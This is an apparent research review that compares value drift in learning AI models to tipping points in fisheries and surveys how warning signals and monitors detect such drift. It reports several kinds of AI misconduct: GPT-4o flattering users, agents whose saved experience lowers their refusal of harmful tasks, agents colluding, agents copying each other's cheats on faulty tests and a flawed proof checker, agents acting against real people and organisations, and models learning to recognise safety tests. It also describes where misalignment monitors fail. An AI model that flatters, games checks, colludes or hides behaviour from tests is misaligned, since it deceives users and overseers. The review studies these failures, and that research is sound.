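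The update had passed its formal tests. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

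The user trial was a poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter users would have done well. Catch rates misled the managers of northern cod in a similar way, because skippers were good at finding the remaining fish.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

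OpenAI then promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another, so users would have seen an abrupt change even if the model responded smoothly to the new reward. The abruptness therefore doesn't show that the model passed a tipping point. Finding a threshold would require training versions with different weights on the ratings and comparing how much they flatter. The amplifying loop also had little time to operate, because OpenAI withdrew the model before ratings of its flattering answers could have much effect on a successor's training.

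### Agents that learn from their own experience

Shao and colleagues use the word *misevolution* for harmful changes that an agent brings about through its own learning. One of their coding agents worked through three rounds of software problems and saved lessons from them. With those lessons in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests on which it did the harmful task rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The agent was tested only before and after, so we can't tell whether its behavior changed gradually or suddenly.

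Another test tracked the change over time. A customer-service agent dealt with 100 rounds of simulated customers and answered ten test questions every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until round 60, then jumped. Shortly before the jump, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The jump resembles an epidemic pushing a fish stock over a boundary more than slowly rising pressure bringing the stock to a fold. But each check used only ten questions, and nobody tested whether the agent would recover if later customers rated its refunds badly.

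*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that agents go through a "phase transition" from the behaviour they were trained for to whatever their surroundings reward. In one experiment, an agent could answer a maths problem directly, which took 0.2 units off its score, or use a coding tool, which took off 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On a hard problem, the tool therefore raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The agents first gained experience on simple problems, where they rarely needed the tool, and then faced hard ones. The table gives the percentage of tool use after each round of experience.

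| Round | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.6 | 45.2 | 59.2 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 45.9 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 27.4 | 37.6 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 47.1 | 24.8 | 28.7 | 17.2 |

The decline looks like drift rather than a tipping point. Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop for the Qwen models between rounds 2 and 3, but their own figures show it earlier for all three. The model trained by reinforcement lost 16 points in the first round and about 5 in the last, so it seemed to be settling towards a new level. Its accuracy on hard problems also fell, from 59.2 to 45.2 percent, so the training helped at first, but the model ended up less accurate than the one without extra training. Whether a habit of using a calculator-like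 tool counts as a value is debatable.

In a larger study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience alone can make agents less safe. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful tasks in web browsers and simulated households. The models were less safe in all 21 comparisons. GPT-4o, for example, carried out 50 percent of the harmful browser tasks in one test set, up from 37 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23 percent, up from 17.

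The likely reason is that the memories describe how to get things done and rarely describe refusing. Zhao and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that long prompts confuse the models. In a version of the experiment where the agents kept adding memories as they worked, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 percent, but it was 38 percent when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

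Some of the increase came from agents becoming better able to complete harmful tasks, rather than more willing to do so. In these cases, the memory mainly corrected the format of an agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed. This explained 5 percent of the newly unsafe cases for GPT-4o in the browser and 39 percent for Claude in the household. Harmful behaviour rose quickly at first and then levelled off, with no model returning to its original level, but safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

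*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) objected that earlier studies hadn't shown that the learning itself caused the failures. The researchers paired each learning agent with a copy that couldn't learn and gave both the same work as a personal assistant. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their copies failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests that the copies would pass and the learning agents would fail, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks.

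The results for all the tests tried during the search are more informative. Learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and the copies failed 833, or 24 percent. Even this gap may be too large, because the search still targeted failures by the learning agents. But learning also raised the share of completed tasks from 35.7 to 47.2 percent in the selected tests. In one typical failure, an agent had rewritten a tool so that it hid private details only on request.

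*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save reusable procedures and are sometimes given malicious tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures, but only 15 caused harm in a new session, because the agent first had to find and reuse the procedure.

There seem to be no published failures to replicate either of the 2025 papers. Later studies also find that safety tends to decline, but they agree much less about by how much. Averages may also hide sudden changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents' average performance can improve while a few agents lose abilities severely. Pooled ecological data can hide thresholds in the same way.

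Drift can also happen without consistent pressure. Lam and colleagues modelled an agent's behaviour as a random walk, in which each experience pushes it slightly in some direction and no single step would look unusual. In the earlier model of a fish stock, recovery kept the variance at σ²/(2|λ|). With nothing to pull an agent back, the variance is σ²t and grows for as long as the agent keeps learning. The simulated agents had diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats this figure as correct only to within about a factor of ten.

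### A tipping point in a group

Han and colleagues found much better evidence of tipping when they put eight agents together. In each round, every agent chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew to, for example, 1.2 times its previous amount. If too few did, it shrank to 0.8 times that amount, while the capital of those who stayed out didn't change. All the agents then saw each other's choices and the results.

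Suppose that success requires four colluders, and that an agent expects each of the other seven to collude with probability p. Colluding is profitable on average if the chance that at least three others join is more than half, which is true when p is above a critical value of about 0.36. The critical value is 0.09 if success requires two colluders, 0.64 if it requires six, and 0.91 if it requires eight. More agents should try colluding when p is above the critical value, and colluders should give up when p is below it because they lose capital.

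The simulations broadly followed this pattern. Collusion grew from round to round when two or four colluders were enough to succeed, and often fell almost to zero when success required six or eight. In the four-colluder game, training against collusion lowered the starting rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent, almost exactly the critical value, but the rate then climbed again.

This is a true tipping point, because the same rules can sustain either a group in which everyone colludes or one in which nobody does. But the researchers built it into the payoffs, and any population that copies success would probably behave similarly. The experiment lasted only three rounds, but it does show that testing agents one at a time can miss a risk, because whether a mildly collusive agent is dangerous depends on the other agents.

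### Cheating that spreads

Behaviour can also spread between agents whose weights never change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

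Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Most of this effect came from a single accepted cheat. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 percent for a related model.

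The starting rate of 44 percent is much higher than 7 percent, probably because one sentence in the team instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. The agents seem to have taken it as permission to cheat. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Rejection may not have stopped the copying because a cheat gives other agents a working method.

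Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where nobody posted warnings, cheating on one problem rose from 11 percent of agents in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later.

The cheating spread between agents, but copying was not the only cause. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3 percent of the network's agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11 percent must have started on their own. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test was enough to make 14 percent of agents cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though those networks also contained a planted cheater. Cheating therefore doesn't always spread,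 and the experiments don't identify a number of cheaters above which it will.

The agents' habits didn't last long either. When the same conversation continued with a new problem, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had seen a cheat accepted and 32 percent among those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. This is more like following a local custom than acquiring a new value.

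Models also differ in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. That may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A similar spread occurred among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that they had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Within 27 minutes, the program had accepted false proofs for the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Although only 14 percent of the agents cheated, they spoiled all the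 remaining results.

There is less evidence from outside such experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some reasoned that they should continue because others had already begun. It is unclear how strong this influence was, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

These cheats could have a more lasting effect if a developer trained the next model on work the group had accepted. The group's temporary custom would then enter the new model's weights, and the model might bring it to every team it joined. Vaid lists this as an open problem.

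## Can a change in values be detected during training before it shows in behaviour?

Testing a model's behaviour at every checkpoint detects a harmful change only after it has happened, so researchers have looked for earlier signs in the training process and in the network's internal activity. In small networks, one such sign has appeared well before a new capability, with very few false alarms. Results for values are weaker, and the best-tested monitor of misalignment usually raises its alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour changes.

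Ecologists came to judge a warning signal by how early it appears, how often it appears when no shift follows, and whether researchers set the detection rule before seeing the data. The same standards suit warning signals for neural networks.

### Test examples that begin to move together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer, 2026) starts from the idea that a new skill affects many examples at once. For example, a network that is about to learn to carry digits should get slightly better or worse at all sums with a carry at the same time, even before its average score improves.

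The developer chooses a fixed set of n test examples, called the probe set, and regularly records the network's loss on each one during training. The covariance between examples i and j over the latest W records is

C(i,j) = (1/W) · Σₜ (ℓᵢ(t) − ℓ̄ᵢ) · (ℓⱼ(t) − ℓ̄ⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ(t) is the loss on example i at record t, and ℓ̄ᵢ is its average over the window. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern in which losses rise and fall together, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly they do so. Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues:

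spectral heat capacity = (1/n) · Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄)²

participation ratio = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

The heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues, and it rises when one shared pattern starts to dominate. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns matter. With four test examples and four eigenvalues of 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the eigenvalues change to 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the heat capacity rises to 2.4 and the participation ratio falls to 1.2.

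Hennick and Corlouer tried the method in four settings: simplified "deep linear" networks, sudden generalisation after memorising, the formation of a circuit for copying repeated text, and emergent misalignment. The heat capacity gave early warning in all four with almost no tuning. But they already knew that each setting contained a transition, and as Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, they reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. Losses should also move together when a network learns a skill gradually, so a rise in heat capacity may not mean an abrupt change is coming.

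Methods of this kind may give no warning of some transitions. The network is like a ball in a valley, jostled by the randomness of training. In a *second-order* transition, the valley floor flattens, which produces critical slowing down. In a *first-order* transition, another valley becomes the better one, but the old valley keeps its steep sides. The ball's behaviour looks normal until a random push carries it over the ridge.

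*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that sudden generalisation is an escape of this second kind. In its minimal model, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, because large batches and low learning rates both reduce the noise. If that holds more widely, the moment of escape depends partly on chance. Hennick and Corlouer's method may still detect a network that has found a route to the new state but hasn't yet moved far enough along it to behave differently. That is useful, but it detects a change only after it has started.

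The probe set also limits which changes a developer can detect. A set of arithmetic problems is unlikely to reveal that a model is becoming more prone to flattery, just as a survey of total fish numbers can miss a change in the ratio of young fish to adults. For a network trained on a small task, a random sample of examples covers most of what it does. A large language model has far more kinds of behaviour, so a developer would have to guess in advance which values might change and choose examples that depend on them.

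### When the order of two batches matters

*Grokking* is the name for the sudden generalisation in those experiments. A network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to solve them. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looked for a warning by training a network briefly on two batches of examples, A and B, in both orders. The measure compares the resulting weights:

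D = ‖θ(A then B) − θ(B then A)‖ / ( ‖η·g(A)‖ · ‖η·g(B)‖ )

θ is the full set of weights, g is the gradient for a batch, and η is the step size. If the gradients are the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and D is zero. If the loss surface is curved, the step for the first batch changes the gradient for the second. Xu's alarm sounds when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its level early in training.

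Xu used two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the commands, 12 of 13 runs generalised. In 11 of them the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before generalisation, and the twelfth generalised with no alarm. On the brackets, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and according to the run-by-run results, the alarm came 200 to 65,000 steps before generalisation in all 15.

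These lead times are long, but the alarm is little help in predicting when the change will come. In three bracket runs with the same settings, the alarm sounded at step 200 each time, and the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two of the command runs, it sounded at step 1,500, and the networks generalised at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

D can also rise when no shift follows, which makes it a less reliable alarm. A companion paper, Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports 108 runs on six arithmetic formulas, two of which the networks never learned to generalise. At the standard learning rate, D rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in all 12 successful runs, but it also rose to between 30 and 50 times its early level on the two formulas that never generalised. D eventually grew far more in the successful runs,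 by a factor of at least 513, but the two groups overlapped early in training. Xu therefore treats the rise as necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. The later paper reports "no false positives", but this means only that its control runs failed to generalise, and the alarm may still have gone off in them.

Xu then altered training to test whether the curvature contributes to the change or merely accompanies it. Restricting updates to the directions in which the weights had mostly been moving delayed or prevented generalisation on all three kinds of task. Random restrictions of intermediate strength made little difference on arithmetic. Amplifying D had no effect on arithmetic, but a single large push brought generalisation on the bracket task forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. On the commands, mild noise led to generalisation at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500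 without noise, while a large push prevented generalisation. D therefore seems to track something these networks need, but raising it does not reliably cause the change.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a different signal, which gave an average warning of about 12,000 steps over ten runs and explained roughly half the variation in the time remaining. However, the study counts the warning from when its prediction first came within 20 percent of the true figure, which an observer could know only afterwards. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports early signs of training crashes, but a crash is a numerical failure and gives a developer no information about values.

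### A forecast with a date

Howe set out to measure how well such signals forecast *induction*, a simple form of copying. If "blue kettle" has appeared once in a text, a network capable of induction should predict "kettle" when "blue" appears again. Howe trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on an artificial language with repeated passages. A network counted as having the capability once its advantage on repeated text passed a fixed level in two consecutive tests.

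Induction has a known precursor, a component called a previous-token head that links each token to the one before it. The network needs this link to find what followed "blue" the last time it appeared. Howe's alarm sounded when the head's score passed a threshold.

Thirty two-layer transformers, identical except for their random starting points, acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the networks triggered it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

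Howe used the forecast errors from 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval that should contain the true time in 90 percent of cases. It contained the true time in all 15 other runs. Guessing the same time for every run would have been much less accurate, since the true times were spread over 1,750 steps.

A further 15 networks could not acquire induction, ten because they never saw repeated passages and five because they had only one layer. The rule raised no alarms for these. Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new networks. The interval was right for all 10 wider networks trained with less repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. The rule also raised no false alarms for the six networks in these tests that could not acquire induction.

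Howe next tried to make the rule fail. In the earlier languages, looking back one token helped only when passages repeated. Howe designed a language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one, so a network would develop the precursor whether or not it could learn induction. The precursor gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs. Several warm years in a row can similarly cause false alarms in a lake's warning indicators.

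Howe solved the problem with a combined rule, specified before the test, that required both the precursor and a slight early improvement in copying at the same check. The rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that did acquire induction, it ranked the acquisition dates perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying was no better as an alarm by itself, misfiring in 2 of 10 runs. Because the combined rule includes copying performance, it is partly a behavioural test.

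The 975-step lead depended on how fast the networks learned. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap became 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84 percent of the time it took to acquire the capability, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict that the capability is acquired between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule was right in all 5 runs at a previously untested learning rate, though its interval is much wider than 300 steps.

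This comes closest to what ecologists would ask for, but there are reasons for caution. There were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the actual rate could still be as high as 9 percent. Howe tested only one capability in tiny networks, and registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with a third party. In larger public models, the precursor appeared before induction in all seven sets of checkpoints. But each set comes from a single run, so they can't show whether the precursor would predict differences in timing between runs.

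Howe's failed warning signals are at least as useful as the successful ones. In earlier work on 466 grokking runs, one internal signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On fresh runs it raised false alarms, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method. Another forecaster gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms, but its median lead fell to zero when the training method changed. The new method had disrupted the features that kept false alarms low. A company that changes its training method every few months should expect to retest its monitors each time.

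Howe knew what to look for because years of research had shown which component induction depends on. The larger obstacle for values is that nobody has identified a comparable precursor of honesty or of a willingness to accept correction.

### Character traits as directions inside a model

If no precursor is known, a developer can try to measure the trait itself. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found that traits such as evil and sycophancy correspond to directions in these activations, and they called these directions *persona vectors*.

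Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. The researcher prompts the model to show a trait, and separately to suppress it. A judge model discards answers that don't do what the prompt asked or don't make sense. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

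At each checkpoint, a developer can measure how far the model's activations on ordinary prompts have moved along the persona vector v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring as a use of these vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning, and that adding or subtracting them can induce or suppress misalignment. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something real about a model's character, but it doesn't show that activations shift before behaviour changes.

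Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Usable vectors for these traits appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and even these could steer the finished chatbot. Finding a direction for evil is therefore no cause for alarm, because an ordinary model has one almost from the start. The useful measure is how far the model moves along it. The vectors also rotated during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 70 degrees. Most of this rotation happened early, so a vector should be more dependable during fine-tuning than over a whole pretraining run.

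A persona vector may also pick up more than one trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested applying the vectors during fine-tuning to keep a model from acquiring a trait. This only partly suppressed the trait, and the vectors seemed to overlap with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The overlap mostly improved safety, but not for sycophancy in a Llama model. A monitor could therefore show a change in character when the model has mainly changed how often it refuses. The study used only one run per setting, so the size of this problem is uncertain. The "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found by another method is similarly broad. The pretraining texts that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters.

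### A monitor for emergent misalignment

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough test of whether such readings can give early warning. They extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models and measured every ten steps how far the average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

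For each model, they used four datasets to fit a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings, then tested it on three other datasets. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 test checkpoints met that threshold.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
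|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, boosted trees | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits, linear formula | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One "evil" persona vector, linear formula | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The best version made very few errors. But with a linear formula, the seven traits did no better overall than a single persona vector like Chen's, so their advantage depends on the more flexible formulas. The persona vector rarely missed a dangerous checkpoint, but it flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

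The best monitor gave almost no advance notice. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, 4 triggered the alarm beforehand, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards, so the median lead was zero. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been real early warnings.

Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the monitor was reacting to any fine-tuning. They trained each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. For Llama, the harmless training moved the readings 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21 percent as high. The monitors, which the researchers left unchanged for this test, missed 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 percent of safe ones.

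The monitor did worse outside the conditions used to calibrate it. When training updated all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. One version missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16.4 percent after recalibration. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when the new training began, which is a serious weakness for a system that keeps learning. Calibration also needs strong examples of misalignment. When the researchers removed most of them, the monitor missed 68 percent of dangerous checkpoints.

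An earlier signal may exist. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the size of the gradient peaks well before behaviour changes in alignment fine-tuning. But a large gradient only means that training is pushing hard on the weights, which can also happen with harmless data that is new to the model. Rao and colleagues found that internal spikes don't always coincide with a change in behaviour. Showing that such a peak is a warning would require counting how often it appears in matched harmless runs like those on extreme sports.

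The onset of misalignment is also harder to define than the onset of induction. Howe could define induction by a fixed margin on a copying test, but Domingues and colleagues found that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions. Nghiem and colleagues reduced the concern about the judge by having a second model grade the answers. Its ratings of dangerous or safe matched the first judge's on all 36 test runs.

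An alarm that gives no advance warning can still be useful if the developer has saved a recent checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested behaviour every 5 steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early sacrificed little task performance. An internal monitor is therefore useful only if it takes less compute than frequent behavioural tests or detects something they miss. Nghiem's monitor takes little compute once calibrated, and because it doesn't rely on the model's answers, it might be harder for a model to fool. Nobody has yet tested it on a model that hides its misbehaviour.

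### Predicting the change from the data

A forecast made before training starts gives the longest lead time. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The task was to predict, from the data and a description of the model, whether fine-tuning would make each failure clearly more common.

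Leading AI models did poorly when just asked for a probability. Claude Fable 5 was right 51 percent of the time on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give 50. The researchers got better results by having a model inspect the dataset and rate how consistently and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common the failure usually was and how often the model being trained already showed it. Given one case that went wrong and one that didn't, this forecaster assigned the higher risk to the case that went wrong about 80 percent of the time.

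The test was demanding in that both the datasets and the five strongest models were new to the forecaster. But the failures were answers to multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in open conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary training data, the models usually did better on these questions, but in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was within the margin of error. For now, a developer could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which datasets to examine first, but would still have to test the trained model.

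## In which respects is a learning model unlike a fishery?

Developers can forecast a model's behaviour from its training data, but fisheries managers have no real equivalent because nobody chooses what the fish will learn. Developers have other advantages too, but they also face problems that fisheries managers don't. Each ecological lesson rests on assumptions about the system, and some of those assumptions fail for neural networks.

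### What a developer can read, restore and repeat

Fisheries scientists estimate a stock from samples, whereas a developer can read every weight in a model exactly. But nobody can yet calculate a model's values from its weights, so developers still have to estimate those values from tests.

Checkpoints weaken the lesson about hysteresis more than any other difference does. A collapsed stock in the harvest model recovers only after a deep cut in fishing, but a developer can restore an earlier model at once. If the data and rewards stay the same, restoring a checkpoint only delays the same outcome, as does any other direct change to the system's state. It also does not change anything outside the weights, including users' habits and the notes that agents have saved.

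Developers can also repeat an experiment with proper controls. Ecologists had only one Peter Lake to work with, whereas Howe could train dozens of networks, including blocked ones as controls. A developer who counts every run also knows the total number of cases (N), which Norberg and colleagues found missing in ecology. This makes adaptive management more promising for AI than it was for fisheries, where most programmes never got as far as running an experiment.

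This advantage has limits. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, so most controlled comparisons use small models or short fine-tuning runs, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. Experiments on models can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

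The developer also chooses the objective and the data, while a fisheries manager can't redesign the food web. Changing a driver is therefore a much stronger option for the developer, but a badly chosen target is also more dangerous, because training adjusts every weight to meet it. For example, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because of a small flaw in how Cursor counted its examples.

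### Training that does not settle

The theory of critical slowing down assumes that a system stays near an equilibrium, but training often doesn't. Developers usually calculate each update from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the standard approximation:

dθ = −∇L(θ) · dt + √(η/S) · C(θ)^½ · dW

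θ is the full set of weights, L the loss, η the learning rate and S the number of examples in a batch. C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. The equation resembles the earlier one for a disturbed fish stock, except that the random pushes on the fish had a fixed size. Here they depend on the weights, and they tend to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

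Rising variance, one of the standard warning signals, can disappear in a learning model if the noise weakens as the curvature falls. In a direction with curvature h, the weights recover at rate h, and their variance settles at the strength of the noise divided by 2h. If the noise is fixed, a fall in h from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the variance fourfold. If the noise is proportional to h, the variance doesn't change. Autocorrelation still rises, from 0.45 to 0.82 for measurements one unit of time apart. In real networks the noise is only roughly proportional to h, so the variance may still rise weakly.

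Developers also tend to lower the learning rate during training. Halving it doubles the number of steps the weights need to recover, so autocorrelation rises even though no shift is coming. Variance, meanwhile, falls by half. An analyst who waits for both statistics to rise would avoid this false alarm but would miss a real change of the kind just described.

A model's weights may keep circulating even after the loss stops falling. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) attributes this to uneven noise and to flat directions in the loss. According to *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017), small batches or high learning rates put training drastically out of equilibrium. Hastings and Wysham had already shown that ecological models that never settle can shift without the usual warning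 signs.

Training routinely runs close to a limit of stability, whereas a fishery close to its own limit, a fold, is in danger. When developers use every example at each step, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Researchers call this the *edge of stability*. Small batches usually keep the curvature lower. In a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 200, that factor is −1, so the weights jump to the opposite side of the valley and back again. The corresponding factor for a fishery approaches +1 near a fold.

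These differences weaken the case for general-purpose warning statistics, but they matter much less for a signal like Howe's, which relies on a known component of the network rather than on the theory of slow recovery.

It is also unclear whether learning models show hysteresis. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) predicts that at low learning rates the weights will occupy one of several "ponds", which merge when the rate rises and separate when it falls. Two networks trained with the same settings could then stay in different ponds because of their histories. But Huang and Deng review evidence that paths of low loss connect separately trained networks. Neither source shows whether a model's values have alternative stable states, since two networks can have the same loss and behave differently.

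### Billions of dimensions

The harvest model has one variable, while a large network has billions. Boerlijst and colleagues showed that a manager who measures the wrong combination of species or age groups can see no warning, and a network has far more wrong combinations to choose from. Suppose a change in character occurs along one direction in a layer with 4,096 activations. A monitor that follows a randomly chosen direction will typically register less than 2 percent of the movement, because the typical overlap between two random directions is 1/√4096.

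The problem is smaller than the number of weights suggests, however. Huang and Deng report that in trained networks the loss curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in most others, and that training moves mainly along the steep ones. Persona vectors also suggest that a single direction can have a large effect on a model's character. A developer who knows which directions matter has a much smaller system to monitor.

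Little pulls the weights back along the flat directions, so small pushes can accumulate, as they did in Lam's random walk. Recovery there is slow from the beginning, so there is no slowing down to detect. The advice of Scheffer and colleagues to manage slow variables seems to fit this case better than the advice to watch for slower recovery.

### Faster change, and releases that nobody can undo

Cod take years to mature, and fishery managers still reacted too late, but models can change in months. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research from Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, on whether Chinese models recognise that they are being tested. Within a few months, these models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

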